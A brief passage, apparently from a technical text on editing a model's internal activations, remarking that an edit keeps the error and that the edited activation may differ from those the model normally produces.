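This keeps the error and isolates the effect of the edit. The new activation may still be unlike any that the model normally produces.
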